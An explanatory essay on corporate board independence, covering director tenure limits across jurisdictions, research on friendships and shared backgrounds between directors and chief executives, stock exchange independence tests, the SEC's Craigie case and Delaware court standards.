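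Co-option has a similar problem, because a powerful chief executive may obtain both high pay and a sympathetic board without either causing the other. Graham, Kim and Leary (2017), in *CEO Power and Board Dynamics*, used US data from 1918 to 2011 and found that many directors are replaced when a new chief executive arrives. Board independence rises that year, then declines each year the chief executive stays, while pay rises. They interpret this as a bargaining process in which chief executives gain power over time and use it to shape the board.

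Coles and colleagues used a rule change to try to separate cause from effect. In 2002 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began to require a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short mostly added new independent directors, who joined under a sitting chief executive, so a reform intended to strengthen boards also increased co-option. When the researchers used this change in their analysis, their results were broadly the same as before. Other reforms took effect at the same time, though, and while the researchers tried to allow for them, it is difficult to do so completely.

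Survivorship bias affects any comparison between long-serving directors and newer ones. In an invented group of 100 new directors, 50 regularly challenge management and 50 rarely do. Each year, 15% of the remaining challengers and 5% of the remaining others resign or are not renominated. After nine years, about 12 challengers and 32 others are left. The share of challengers has fallen from half to about a quarter, although nobody's judgement has changed. A researcher who looked only at the nine-year directors would think that long service had made them passive.

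Selection can also make long-serving directors look better than they are, if boards keep the capable ones and drop the rest. Replacing directors after a fixed time addresses the cause if service itself wears down judgement. But if the directors who challenge executives leave early, a nine-year limit comes too late, and whoever chooses the replacements may again select for agreeableness.

### Tenure limits in force

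Huang and Hilary wrote in 2018 that most recommended limits on independent directors' tenure outside the United States were between nine and 12 years, and that companies could nearly always exceed them if they explained why. Singapore and Hong Kong have since adopted firmer limits.

| Place | Limit for an independent director | Effect of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Nine years | The board must explain itself if it still considers the director independent |
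| France | 12 years | The director stops counting as independent under the Afep-Medef code, unless the company explains a departure |
| Singapore | Nine years | The director stops counting as independent, and neither the board nor shareholders can waive this |
| Hong Kong | Nine years | The same, after a transition that ends in 2031 |
| India | Two consecutive terms of up to five years each | The director must leave, and cannot return or work with the company in another role for three years |
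| United States (NYSE and Nasdaq) | None | The board decides whether long service matters |

Hong Kong previously allowed shareholders to vote for an independent director to stay beyond nine years, and Singapore had its own voting system until 2023. India sets its limit by law, in the Companies Act 2013, rather than in a voluntary code. In the United States, pressure comes from investors instead. Huang and Hilary cite a 2013–14 survey by Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, in which 74% of investors considered long tenure a problem.

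In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) publishes a governance code for listed companies, which must follow each of its detailed provisions or explain why they have not. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2025* (2025), a legal guide, reports that the code includes more than nine years' service among the circumstances likely to impair, or appear to impair, a director's independence. Accountants make a similar distinction between independence in fact and independence in appearance. A board may still decide that a long-serving director is independent if the annual report explains the decision.

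A board's chair has a separate nine-year limit. According to the FRC's web page on the current code, *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), the period starts when the person first joins the board, even if they become chair later. The company can extend it for a limited time to help with succession, particularly if the chair was already an outside director when appointed.

The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) sets out what a company should include when it explains a departure from the code: the background, a convincing reason, the risks and what it is doing about them, and the date by which it expects to comply, if there is one. A company that keeps a chair for longer than nine years should give clear reasons and the criteria it used. The FRC criticizes companies that justify a chair who was not independent when appointed only by citing skills, experience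 and continuity, because they could say the same about almost anyone. It also found several companies that claimed full compliance when they had departed from the code.

The regulator doesn't want companies to treat nine years as an absolute limit. Board Agenda's *UK watchdog highlights governance code flexibility* (2026) reports that the FRC's chief, Richard Moriarty, encouraged boards to use the code's flexibility and cited Marks & Spencer and British American Tobacco, which both offered their chairs more time. *Governance reporting clarity improved culture remains weak*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, describes the FRC's last review of reporting under the previous code. The review identified 25 companies that disclosed departures from the code, with tenure among the most common subjects, and found that most of the explanations were good.

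Comply-or-explain only works if someone outside the board reads the explanation and is prepared to object, because the directors who write it are colleagues of the person it concerns and may have grown close to that person over the same years. The FRC expects investors to judge the explanations and challenge weak ones.

### Is any cut-off arbitrary?

Directors don't suddenly lose their independence after nine years. Critics of tenure limits can point to Huang and Hilary's curve, which is nearly flat around its top and peaks at different lengths of service in different companies. A fixed limit also discards expertise, and this loss is greatest in businesses that take years to understand.

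Huang and Hilary's turning point of ten years is an average across a whole board, so it can't be compared directly with a nine-year limit on each director's service. If every outside director served exactly nine years and the appointments were evenly spaced, the average at any moment would be about four and a half years. An average of ten would need terms of about 20 years. Taken literally, their results would suggest that a strict nine-year limit makes many boards too inexperienced, though the effect on company value is small and a limit may have other purposes.

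A better defence of a cut-off is that it spares directors from judging their colleagues. Without one, the board has to decide whether a particular person has become too close to management, which is hard to prove and unpleasant to say to someone after nine years. A bright-line test, which disqualifies a person on a stated fact without weighing circumstances, will sometimes be wrong, but it treats everyone alike and a powerful chief executive cannot argue with it. Requiring the company to explain why it is keeping a director past the cut-off is a compromise that lets it retain someone exceptional if it makes the case in public.

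Staggered renewal, in which a board replaces one or two directors at a time, preserves some of the expertise that would otherwise be lost. Newcomers can learn from people who remember earlier decisions, and the board always includes someone who did not take part in them. Huang and Hilary found some evidence that long average tenure was less damaging to company value on boards that mixed long-serving and newer directors, although the corresponding results for return on assets were not statistically significant.

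Another reply is to reclassify long-serving directors as not independent and let them stay. The UK Institute of Directors' *Governance Explainer Director Independence* notes that the British code allows such directors on the board but recommends that at least half the board, leaving out the chair, be independent. On the invented board, the directors with 14 and 12 years' service would lose their independent status under a nine-year rule, leaving six independent directors out of ten. The board would keep their knowledge and stop presenting them as impartial, but they would still vote and might be its most influential members. India's rule prevents this by requiring such directors to leave the board altogether.

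Suppose two new outside directors replace the two long-serving directors on the invented board while the same chief executive remains in office. Co-option, the share of directors appointed after the chief executive took office, rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The share of directors who are independent and were there before the chief executive falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Tenure rules do not measure these changes. Keeping the two veterans on the board but no longer classifying them as independent would have left co-option at 0.5. A tenure limit can therefore reduce familiarity while making the board more dependent on the chief executive, unless someone else chooses the new directors.

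## What studies of friendship and shared background find

Companies do not publish their directors' friendships, so researchers infer them from biographies. They record where directors and chief executives studied, worked, grew up and volunteered, and treat an overlap as a sign that two people may be close. They then test whether boards with many overlaps behave differently from other boards.

### Measuring friendship from biographies

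An overlap in two people's backgrounds may matter because it brought them together. A director and a chief executive who both help run the same museum, for example, have probably talked often. An overlap can also matter between strangers, because people tend to like and seek out others who resemble them, a tendency sociologists call homophily.

| Shared fact | What it may indicate | What it misses |
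|---|---|---|
| University | Friendship as students, or loyalty to the institution | Whether they ever met, especially at a large university |
| Past employer or outside board | Years of working together | Whether they got on, and whether the link only reflects expertise in the same industry |
| Military service | A similar formative experience | Differences in branch, place and decade |
| Home region | Similar habits and tastes | The size of a region, which may have tens of millions of people |
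| Club or charity | Contact that both people chose | Members who never attend, and memberships at different times |

None of these measures detects a friendship between neighbours. Surveys can detect one because researchers ask people about their friendships, as Westphal did in his study of advice between chief executives and directors. But surveys reach only people willing to answer, and a director may not want to describe the chief executive as a friend.

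Mistakes in identifying friendships usually make their effect look smaller than it is. For example, suppose that 20 of 100 directors, each at a different company, are friends with their chief executive, and that each friendship adds $1 million to the chief executive's pay. A biographical measure flags 20 directors, but only ten of them are friends. The other ten friends are among the 80 directors it didn't flag, so friends make up 50% of the flagged group and 12.5% of the rest. A researcher comparing the two groups would find a pay gap of $375,000, less than half the true effect. This assumes that the mistakes are random. If the measure also picks up something else that raises pay, such as working in a highly paid industry, the gap could be too large.

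### A rule that requires two ties

Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It Pays to Have Friends*, applied this approach to the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies, using data from 1996 to 2005. They first classified directors conventionally, by their financial and family ties to the chief executive or the company. They then classified a director as socially dependent if he or she had at least two of six things in common with the chief executive. The detailed figures below come from another version of the study, which has the same main result.

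The table applies the rule to an invented director. She is 60, was born in Illinois, studied economics at the University of Michigan and runs a hospital group. The chief executive is 58, was born in Ohio, studied engineering at the same university and has always worked in the car industry.

| Criterion | Result for the invented director |
|---|---|
| Both served in the military | No |
| Same university, with birth dates no more than three years apart | Yes |
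| Born in the same broad US region, or in the same foreign country | Yes, the Midwest |
| Same academic discipline | No |
| Same industry of main employment | No |
| Both socially dependent, through direct ties, on the same third director | No |

She has two ties, so the rule classifies her as socially dependent, although she and the chief executive may never have met before she joined the board. If she were 62, she would no longer have the university tie and would count as independent. The chief executive's weekly golf partner would also count as independent if he came from Texas, studied law elsewhere and worked in banking.

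Gaps in the data also cause the rule to miss some ties. Hwang and Kim knew the home region of about 67% of the people in their sample and the academic discipline of about 58%, and they counted missing information as no tie.

By the conventional definition, 87% of the boards had a majority of independent directors. When those directors also had to be socially independent, the figure fell to 62%. Reclassifying one or two directors can be enough to remove a majority, so the drop does not mean that a quarter of the boards were full of the chief executive's friends. On the average board, about 30% of directors had a conventional tie, 28% were socially dependent and 42% were one or the other.

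### Pay and dismissal

Hwang and Kim found almost no relationship between a board's conventional independence and the chief executive's pay. But where the board was both conventionally and socially independent, the chief executive earned about $3.3 million a year less, after controlling for company size, past performance and other factors. That is roughly a quarter of the sample's average pay of $12.8 million.

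Pay also followed performance more closely at these companies. When shareholders lost 20%, the chief executive's pay fell by about 18% if the board was independent in both senses, and by about ten percentage points less if it was only conventionally independent.

Hwang and Kim found that chief executives' extra pay predicted slightly worse company results. A fairly large increase in the extra pay (one standard deviation) went with a return on assets about 0.4 percentage points lower in the following year. They were testing an innocent explanation for the extra pay, that a company that is difficult to run may need both an expensive chief executive and a board that gives a lot of advice. They reasoned that in this case the extra pay should not predict worse results.

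The evidence on dismissal is weaker. According to the published abstract, chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs for poor performance when the board was also socially independent. The other version of the study found a difference in the same direction, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Chief executives with socially tied boards were also 3.7 percentage points less likely to leave for any reason in a given year, a result just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

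Later research only partly supports the earlier findings on pay. Balsam, Kwack and Lee (2017), in *Network connections, CEO compensation and involuntary turnover*, found higher pay when a chief executive and a director had a friend in common, but not when the two were directly connected. They suggest that directors with visible ties avoid generous pay because it might cause outrage. Chief executives with either kind of connection were forced out less often. If their explanation is right, public attention discourages directors from overpaying their friends, because outsiders can easily see and criticize pay, but has less effect on a board's quiet decision to keep a chief executive.

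A company can also create a tie by giving money to a charity connected with one of its directors, who may be grateful even without receiving anything personally. *Affiliated Corporate Donations and Director Independence* found that, among companies that made such donations, chief executives received more excess pay (pay above what company characteristics would predict) when the charity was linked to a member of the compensation committee.

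### Elite schools in France

A shared university is a better clue to friendship where the universities are small. France trains much of its business elite at the *grandes écoles*, a few highly selective colleges. According to The Conversation, graduates of two of them, the École Polytechnique and ENA, a school for senior civil servants, often hold the top positions in large companies.

Nguyen (2012), in *Does the Rolodex Matter?*, studied dismissal in this setting, using biographies he compiled from a French business directory (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2012). Chief executives who belonged to the same social networks as some of their directors were less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance. The result held after Nguyen allowed for the chief executive's ability and for the possibility that connected directors had good reason to be patient because they knew more about the company.

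Nguyen also followed chief executives after they were forced out. Only 62% found new employment, and those with good connections were more likely to find a job, and a better one. The same networks may therefore weaken the threat of dismissal by making it less likely and easier to recover from.

His research covers an unusually concentrated elite, so it probably applies more to small professional communities than to two graduates of a large American state university. It also doesn't separate friendship from loyalty to a school. A director might protect a fellow graduate he hardly knows because a public failure would reflect badly on both of them.

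### Friends and colleagues on audit committees

In *The audit committee* (2014), Bruynseels and Cardinaels tried to distinguish friends from professional contacts. They studied US-listed companies from 2004 to 2008, when the law already required every audit committee member to be independent. They recorded three kinds of tie between committee members and chief executives (CPA Practice Advisor, 2014). Employment ties came from working at the same company or sitting on the same outside board, educational ties from graduating from the same institution, and friendship ties from activities outside work.

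Friendship ties went with weaker oversight. Companies whose audit committees had such ties bought fewer services from their auditors and did more earnings management, which means using the discretion in accounting rules to make profits look better or steadier. Professional ties did not seem to do the same harm. This suggests that a rule against every shared employer would exclude many useful people but miss the ties that matter most. However, the "friends" in this study are people who took part in the same activities, and nobody asked them whether they liked each other.

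Outsiders would struggle to check any of this. Bruynseels and Cardinaels used BoardEx, a commercial database with profiles of 600,000 business leaders. They told CPA Practice Advisor that such information costs thousands of dollars, far more than an ordinary investor can afford.

A master's thesis, *Social ties between the CEO/CFO and the Audit committee* (2016), found a similar pattern at companies in the European Union between 2010 and 2015. Ties to the chief financial officer were associated with worse oversight than ties to the chief executive, which makes sense because the chief financial officer prepares the accounts. A single thesis is weak evidence, but this is one of the few attempts to repeat the American work elsewhere.

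Ties among overseers may help. Zhao (2022), in *Network connections within committees and board governance effectiveness*, found less excess pay where compensation committee members were connected to each other, and less earnings management where audit committee members were. Directors who know one another may find it easier to share doubts and raise them together. Boards that want trust could therefore look for it between directors, without recruiting friends of the chief executive.

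### Company value and the deaths of directors

Like research on co-option, these studies have to account for chief executives' influence over who joins the board. Hwang and Kim followed 81 new chief executives and found that the share of socially dependent directors fell from 27% to 25% when the new chief executive arrived, then rose to 28% by the third year. Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, examined new director appointments at 2,083 S&P 1500 companies between 2000 and 2007. They found that new directors had more existing ties to the chief executive at companies whose rules protect managers from shareholders.

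Fracassi and Tate counted a director as connected if there was a single tie, but they defined ties more strictly than Hwang and Kim did. Two people had a tie if they had worked together at another company, currently served together at one, or had graduated from the same school within a year of each other. Shared membership of a club or charity counted only if both people were officers or directors there. The organizations that produced the most ties include the Boy Scouts of America and the Chicago Symphony Orchestra. About 16% of directors were connected by this definition, mostly through past employment or outside activities, with very few connected through education.

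To deal with the problem of choice, the researchers looked at independent directors who died or reached retirement age. They had 101 deaths and 866 retirements, and the director had a tie to the chief executive in 17 and 134 of these cases. As in Huang and Hilary's work on tenure, deaths are useful because company performance does not normally cause them. The comparison works in three steps:

1. Measure the change in the company's value, relative to the book value of its assets, after a connected director leaves.
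2. Measure the same change after an unconnected director leaves, which captures the general effect of losing an experienced director.
3. Subtract the second change from the first.

The difference was about 7% in favour of companies that lost a connected director, or roughly $70 million for a company whose assets the market valued at $1 billion. The gain was concentrated at companies where shareholders had weak rights, as one would expect if shareholders with strong rights can discipline the chief executive themselves. However, the difference between companies with weak and strong shareholder rights was not statistically significant.

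The 7% estimate is uncertain. In most versions of the test, it falls just short of statistical significance. Most of the departures were retirements, which directors can delay. If connected directors tend to stay through a crisis and leave once the company is recovering, the company's value would rise after they left even if they had done no harm. Fracassi and Tate think this unlikely, partly because companies did not appoint more connected directors when performance was poor. The deaths avoid this problem and alone give a similar estimate of about 6%, but they include only 17 connected directors, so the result could be due to chance.

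Even a large sample of deaths would leave some questions open. Connected directors differ from others in ways such as holding more board seats, so a death removes more than a friendship. The method also measures the effect of losing a connected director, not of recruiting one. A chief executive who has to recruit a friend from outside might choose a different kind of person, and the company might be different too.

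### Friendly boards and acquisitions

Acquisitions are a useful test of a board because the chief executive usually proposes the deal and the directors must approve it. Share prices also react within days, so researchers can soon see how investors judge the deal. Fracassi and Tate found that companies with more directors connected to the chief executive made acquisitions more often. Those companies' bids reduced shareholders' wealth by $473 million on average, compared with about $119 million for other companies.

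An average in dollars depends heavily on the largest deals. Research that Schmidt cites found that just 87 acquisitions between 1998 and 2001 cost the buyers' shareholders $397 billion. Percentages describe an ordinary deal better, and in percentages the harm from friendly boards looks smaller and less consistent.

*Costs and benefits of friendly boards during mergers and acquisitions* (Schmidt, 2015) tested Adams and Ferreira's theory that friendly boards can give better advice. The figures here are from Schmidt's doctoral dissertation on the same question (2009) and may differ from those in the article. He examined 7,154 acquisitions between 1994 and 2006 and looked for ties between the chief executive and the board through clubs, charities, university boards and business-school classes. On average, the buyer's shares rose by 0.15% around the announcement if there was a tie and by 0.81%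 if there was not.

Schmidt then scored each company on how much it needed advice and how much its chief executive needed supervision. A company needed more advice if, for instance, it was complex or had an inexperienced chief executive. It needed more supervision if it had plenty of spare cash, few outside investors watching it and a chief executive who was hard to remove.

| Type of company | Effect of a social tie on the buyer's share price | For a buyer worth $10 billion |
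|---|---|---|
| Above-average need for advice | 1.91 percentage points higher | About $190 million gained |
| Above-average need for supervision | 1.38 percentage points lower | About $140 million lost |

Friendly boards seem to have approved more than their share of both the best and the worst acquisitions. Chief executives with ties to their boards made 31% of all acquisitions in the period studied, but 64% of the 87 very costly ones and 58% of those that increased the buyer's value by more than $1 billion.

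This is the best evidence in favour of friendly boards, because it comes from real decisions and shows benefits where the theory predicts them. But it depends on Schmidt's two scores, which combine many characteristics that other researchers might weigh differently. A complex company with an entrenched founder could score highly on both, so these results don't show whether a friend on its board would help.

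Researchers also disagree about whether companies make more acquisitions when their directors have ties to the chief executive. Lee (2012), in *Social Networks, Risk Taking, and Firm Value*, a draft paper on US companies from 2000 to 2010, found that companies with more of these ties made fewer acquisitions. Fracassi and Tate found the opposite for an overlapping period. The two studies measured ties differently, and small differences in what counts as a tie may be enough to change the result.

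UNSW BusinessThink's *Boardroom connections* describes recent research on whether companies that hire a chief executive from outside benefit when a director has worked with the candidate before. It advises boards and investors to consider market transparency. A director's private knowledge of a candidate is presumably more useful when outsiders can learn little for themselves.

### What changes in the rules can show

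Researchers can also get around the problem of choice by studying a rule change, as Coles and colleagues did for co-option, and using companies that already complied as the comparison group. Formal independence rose after the US reforms of the early 2000s, but Fracassi and Tate found no significant change in the share of directors with ties to the chief executive, or in how readily companies appointed them. The rules covered financial and family ties, so a company could comply by appointing a friend of the chief executive.

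Kim and Lu (2016), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, found that when regulation made a board more independent, the chief executive gained more connections among the company's other senior executives, through new appointments and existing social ties. This did not happen at companies where the chief executive's social ties to independent directors increased. Kim and Lu conclude that connections to directors and connections to executives are substitutes, so a chief executive who loses allies on the board may look for them in management.

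These extra ties were not always harmful. Kim and Lu found that closer connections among executives went with better operating performance, but only at companies that outsiders found it hard to get information about.

Unlike a director's death, a rule change therefore shows what happens once companies and executives have adapted to it, including any new allies the chief executive has found. This may be more useful to a regulator, but it doesn't show how much a particular friendship affected a particular director's vote.

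## What stock exchange rules and governance codes test for

The board of each company listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) or Nasdaq must decide which of its own directors are independent, using tests that the exchange writes. The tests cover jobs, money and relatives in detail but do not mention friendship.

### From questionnaire to proxy statement

The process usually begins with a D&O questionnaire, an annual form that companies send to their directors and officers. It covers their jobs, payments from the company, relatives and other connections. The company then compares the answers with the exchange's bright-line tests. A director who fails any of these tests does not count as independent, even if the rest of the board thinks otherwise.

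Under Section 303A.02 of the NYSE Listed Company Manual (2026), a director who passes all the specific tests still doesn't count as independent until the board "affirmatively determines" that the director has no material relationship with the company. This includes indirect relationships through another organization in which the director is a partner, shareholder or officer. The NYSE sets no threshold for "material". It advises boards to consider all relevant facts and circumstances, because no rule can anticipate every conflict.

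The law firm BCLP's *Why can't we be friends* (2024) explains that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, requires companies to identify each independent director in the proxy statement, which shareholders receive before they vote at the annual meeting.

An NYSE company must fill a majority of its board, and every seat on its audit, compensation and nominating committees, with directors the board has found to be independent. A newly listed company has up to a year to comply. If one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors, the company is exempt from all of these requirements except the independent audit committee.

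### What the bright-line tests measure

A director fails the NYSE's tests if any of these facts is true of the director or of an immediate family member:

| Subject | The director | An immediate family member | Look-back period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Was an employee of the company | Was an executive officer of the company | Three years |
| Pay | Received more than $120,000 from the company in any 12 months, apart from board fees and pensions | The same, but pay for a job below executive officer does not count | Three years |
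| Audit firm | Works for the company's auditor, or used to and worked on its audit | Is a partner in the auditor, or works or used to work on the company's audit | None for current jobs, three years for past work on the audit |
| Pay-setting link | Was an executive officer of another company while one of this company's present executives sat on its compensation committee | The same | Three years |
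| Business dealings | Works for a company whose dealings with this one exceeded $1 million or 2% of its own revenue, whichever is greater | Is an executive officer of such a company | Any of the last three financial years |

The pay-setting test comes closest to covering an exchange of favours. A finance director cannot count as independent on another company's board if that company's chief executive helps set the finance director's pay.

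Nasdaq's equivalent, Rule 5605(a)(2), has the same three-year look-back for employment and the same $120,000 limit on pay. Its limit on business dealings is $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater. Suppose a company buys $6 million of parts from a supplier with revenue of $200 million, and the supplier's chief executive sits on the company's board. She is not independent under the NYSE's rule, where the limit is $4 million, but she passes Nasdaq's test because its limit is $10 million.

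The $120,000 limit reflects administrative convenience more than a judgment about how much money would sway a director. Hamilton (2008) reported on his blog that the NYSE raised it from $100,000 to match the amount above which SEC rules required companies to disclose transactions with insiders. Using the same figure for both rules made compliance easier to check.

Donations to a charity do not count as business dealings, even if an independent director runs it. The company must disclose any that exceed $1 million or 2% of the charity's revenue in a year, and the board must consider whether the link is material. The research on corporate donations and chief executives' pay suggests boards should take the question of materiality seriously.

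### Relatives, housemates and friends

The NYSE defines immediate family as a person's spouse, parents, children, siblings and close in-laws, plus anyone except domestic staff who shares the person's home. A director who lives with the company's finance chief therefore fails the employment test, whether they are a couple or only flatmates. If they were an unmarried couple who lived apart, no bright-line test would apply. The tests also do not cover a director whose brother manages one of the company's warehouses, because a warehouse manager is not an executive officer. Companies can also disregard a former spouse, so a director may pass soon after divorcing an executive.

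According to the law firm Gunster's *Nasdaq amends definition of family member sort of*, the SEC approved a change that generally removed stepchildren who don't live with the director from Nasdaq's definition of a family member. The board must still decide whether a director's relationship with such a stepchild could interfere with the director's judgement.

Friendship falls entirely under this general judgement. The NYSE's examples of material relationships are commercial, industrial, banking, consulting, legal, accounting, charitable and familial, "among others". A board can treat a close friendship as material, but the wording gives it little encouragement to do so, because it refers to relationships with the company rather than with individuals.

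The NYSE's rules address personal ties more explicitly for outside advisers than for directors. Before a compensation committee chooses a pay consultant or lawyer, it must consider any "business or personal relationship" between the adviser and the company's executives. The committee may still hire a friend of the chief executive. No equivalent wording requires the board to consider whether the committee's own members are friends of the chief executive.

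### The British list

Provision 10 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, from the FRC, lists circumstances that are likely to impair a director's independence or could appear to. They include:

- employment by the company or its group in the last five years
- a material business relationship with the company in the last three years
- pay from the company beyond a director's fee, including share options, performance-related pay or membership of its pension scheme
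- close family ties with any of its advisers, directors or senior employees
- cross-directorships, or significant links with other directors through other companies or bodies
- representing a significant shareholder
- more than nine years on the board.

The code sets no money limits and does not define "close" or "significant". As with long tenure, a board can still call the director independent in any of these circumstances if it explains why. The law firm White & Case's *Comparison of 2018 UK Corporate Governance Code and 2024 UK Corporate Governance* (2024) shows that the latest revision did not change the list.

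The British list covers more personal ties than the American tests. Two directors who also sit together on a museum's board could have a significant link, even if no money passes between them and neither works for the other. The wording matches the research on shared outside activities fairly well, but it applies only to links with other directors. It would not cover a director who sits on the museum's board with a company head of sales who is not a director.

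The two systems also treat large shareholders differently. The NYSE's concern is independence from management, so even a large shareholding does not by itself stop a director from counting as independent. In Britain, representing a significant shareholder counts against a director, because independence there also means freedom from any one owner.

Provision 10 does not name friendship either, but its list is open-ended and the board must consider "other relevant circumstances". The FRC's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024), which is not mandatory, includes "emotional attachments" among things known to distort directors' judgement. That passage is about decision-making in general, and a board could easily overlook it when deciding which of its members are independent. As in New York, the rule for outsiders is more direct. A company that hires an outside firm to review its board must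 publish any other connection the firm has with the company or with individual directors.

### The proxy advisers

Many large investors take advice on how to vote from Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) or Glass Lewis. Both make recommendations on director elections, executive pay and other matters, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *ISS and Glass Lewis release benchmark policy updates for 2026* (2025). ISS classifies directors itself, so it can treat a director as not independent even if the company's board has decided otherwise. The director may then lose votes, though the company keeps its exchange listing.

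ISS could previously classify directors with unusually high pay as executives, even if they held no management job. JD Supra's *ISS Releases Proposed Policy Updates for 2026 Annual Shareholder Meetings* reports a proposal to classify them as non-independent instead, unless they clearly do an executive's work. ISS reasoned that executive status depends on a person's duties, while independence depends on relationships and incentives.

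Glass Lewis has announced a shift from a single standard to customized voting policies in 2027, according to the law firm Cooley's *ISS Governance Announces US 2026 Benchmark Policy Updates* (2025). Investors who care about friendships on boards could then ask for a stricter policy. But an adviser outside the company can apply it only to friendships that someone has disclosed, and in one recent case even the board did not know about the friendship.

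### The Craigie case

In September 2024 the SEC charged James Craigie, a director of the consumer-goods company Church & Dwight, over a friendship he had not disclosed. He settled without admitting or denying the allegations, which the SEC's *Complaint* (2024) sets out.

Craigie was Church & Dwight's chief executive from 2004 until the end of 2015, and stayed on the board afterwards. The NYSE's three-year look-back period ended at the end of 2018, and the board found him independent as of January 2019. By then, according to the SEC, he had been friends for more than a year with an unnamed executive whom he had begun to mentor around 2017.

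From 2020 the two men and their wives took six international holidays together, to eight countries on five continents. Craigie usually paid for the other couple's business-class flights and luxury accommodation, and spent more than $100,000 on them. He did not do this for anyone else at the company. He asked the executive not to tell colleagues about their first trip. In 2021, when the executive was preparing a presentation to the board, Craigie told him to leave out Craigie's name because including it would "make me appear biased toward you as the next CEO".

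Church & Dwight relied on its annual questionnaire as the main and often the only source of information for judging directors' independence. On the form, the company warned directors to take great care and gave examples of material relationships, including commercial, charitable and family ones. Friendship was not among the examples, but the company made clear that the list was incomplete and asked about "any other relationship" with the company or its management. Craigie answered "no" in 2021, 2022 and 2023. He also had the chance to correct the 2021 and 2022 proxy statements before publication and made no changes.

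The friendship mattered more from 2022, when the chief executive said he was considering retirement and the executive became a candidate to replace him. Craigie told his friend about the confidential search. He also recommended an outside candidate without telling the board that the candidate was the executive's close friend and former supervisor. Craigie and the executive had discussed how appointing this candidate might let the executive take over later. But at a board meeting that August, Craigie was among the directors who voiced concern about the internal candidates, including his friend, which would have looked like independent judgement to colleagues who didn't know about the holidays.

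The company learned of the friendship in early 2023. It halted the search, the chief executive postponed his retirement, and the board decided that Craigie was no longer independent.

The SEC alleged that Craigie violated Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act and Rule 14a-9 by letting shareholders vote for him as an independent director, which made the company's 2021 and 2022 proxy statements misleading. The friendship itself was not the alleged violation. According to the SEC's litigation release, *James R. Craigie* (2024), he agreed, subject to court approval, to a $175,000 penalty, a five-year ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company, and a permanent injunction against further violations.

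### How he passed the tests

None of the NYSE's bright-line tests would have revealed the friendship. Craigie's employment had ended more than three years earlier, and the executive was neither a relative nor a member of his household. The tests for pay and business dealings cover payments that might make a director dependent on the company. In this case the money went from Craigie to the executive, so even a complete record of Craigie's income from Church & Dwight would not have shown it.

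Under the British code, the board would have had to explain why it considered him independent in January 2019, because he had left the chief executive's job only three years before and had been a director for more than 14 years. Neither reason concerns the friendship, and a director with a shorter history at the company could have taken the same holidays without meeting any of the specific criteria on the British list.

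Lawyers found the settlement of little help in judging ordinary friendships. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Enforcement Action Against Church & Dwight Director* (2024) describes "consternation in the legal community" about when a friendship compromises independence, and says the answer depends heavily on the facts. The allegations against Craigie included expensive gifts, repeated concealment and a leaked search, so they don't help much in deciding whether a director who has dinner with the chief executive a few times a year is independent.

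### Fixed rules or judgement

Bright-line tests treat everyone alike and are easy to apply, because a company can check most of them against its payroll and accounts. A director also knows in advance which jobs and contracts to avoid. But the tests exclude a director whose sister-in-law was an executive officer two years ago, even if the two dislike each other, while the chief executive's closest friend can pass.

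A board can take the friendship into account, but, as with long tenure, the directors would be judging a colleague. They may also need him to count as independent. If five of a board's nine directors are independent, reclassifying one leaves four, and the company loses its required majority. The board also normally knows only what the director has told it. Craigie's colleagues could not consider a friendship they had never heard of. Delaware's courts examine such ties themselves, but usually only after a dispute has begun.

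A fixed rule against friendship would be hard to write. A rule barring anyone who has taken a holiday with an executive in the past three years would have disqualified Craigie. But it would also disqualify someone who happened to join the same group tour as an executive, and it would allow someone who has played golf with an executive every Sunday for 20 years.

Companies could more easily improve the questionnaire that directors fill out. A director can honestly believe that a friendship is not a "relationship" with the company, particularly after reading a list of business and family examples. It is harder to misunderstand a question about whether the director has travelled with an executive, stayed in an executive's home, or given or received anything worth more than a stated amount. The answers would give the board facts to judge and would not need to disqualify anyone. The board could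 choose a narrower remedy than removing the director's independent status, such as recusal from decisions about the friend's pay and promotion.

Penalties would also work better with specific questions, because people can overlook their own bias but usually know whether they went on holiday with someone. A director who lied about a shared holiday would find it hard to claim an honest mistake. The method still depends on directors telling the truth. A board that wanted more certainty would have to ask the executives the same questions and compare the answers.

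## How courts decide whether a friendship disqualifies a director

A Delaware court can find that a director isn't independent even if the director passes every stock exchange test, because its judges consider friendships that the exchanges leave to the board. Roughly two-thirds of the largest US companies are registered in Delaware, and its law governs disputes between their directors and shareholders even if a company has its headquarters in California. Specialist judges in the Court of Chancery hear these cases without a jury, and appeals go to the Delaware Supreme Court.

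### When the question comes up

Delaware judges examine a director's independence only when a dispute depends on it. They ask who the director must be independent from and for what purpose, so the same person may be independent for one decision and not for another.

The question often arises in a derivative suit, a claim that a shareholder brings on the company's behalf. The shareholder must first either ask the board to sue (a "demand") or show that asking would be futile because too many directors are compromised.

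If demand is futile, the board can still try to regain control of the case by giving its powers to a special litigation committee of untainted directors, who investigate and may ask the court to end the suit.

When a special committee negotiates a deal with a controlling owner, a court may also have to decide later whether the committee's members were independent of that owner.

The burden of proof differs between these situations. The last row shows the position before Delaware changed its law in 2025.

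| Situation | Who has the burden | What they must show | Evidence they can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shareholder sues without asking the board | The shareholder | Specific facts that create a reasonable doubt about at least half the board | Public sources and any company records the shareholder has inspected |
| A special litigation committee asks to end a suit | The committee | That there is no real factual dispute about its independence, its good faith or the basis for its conclusions | Documents and sworn testimony |
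| A shareholder challenges a controlling owner's deal | The defendants, unless an effective independent committee or an informed vote of the other shareholders shifts the burden | That the price and the process were fair | A full trial record |

If a judge can't tell how close a friendship is, a shareholder who has not yet had access to witnesses will probably lose, because the law presumes that directors are faithful to their duties. A special litigation committee whose member has the same friendship will probably lose too, because the committee has to remove doubt about its independence. So courts can rule differently on similar friendships depending on which side has the burden, even if they agree about how much friendship matters.

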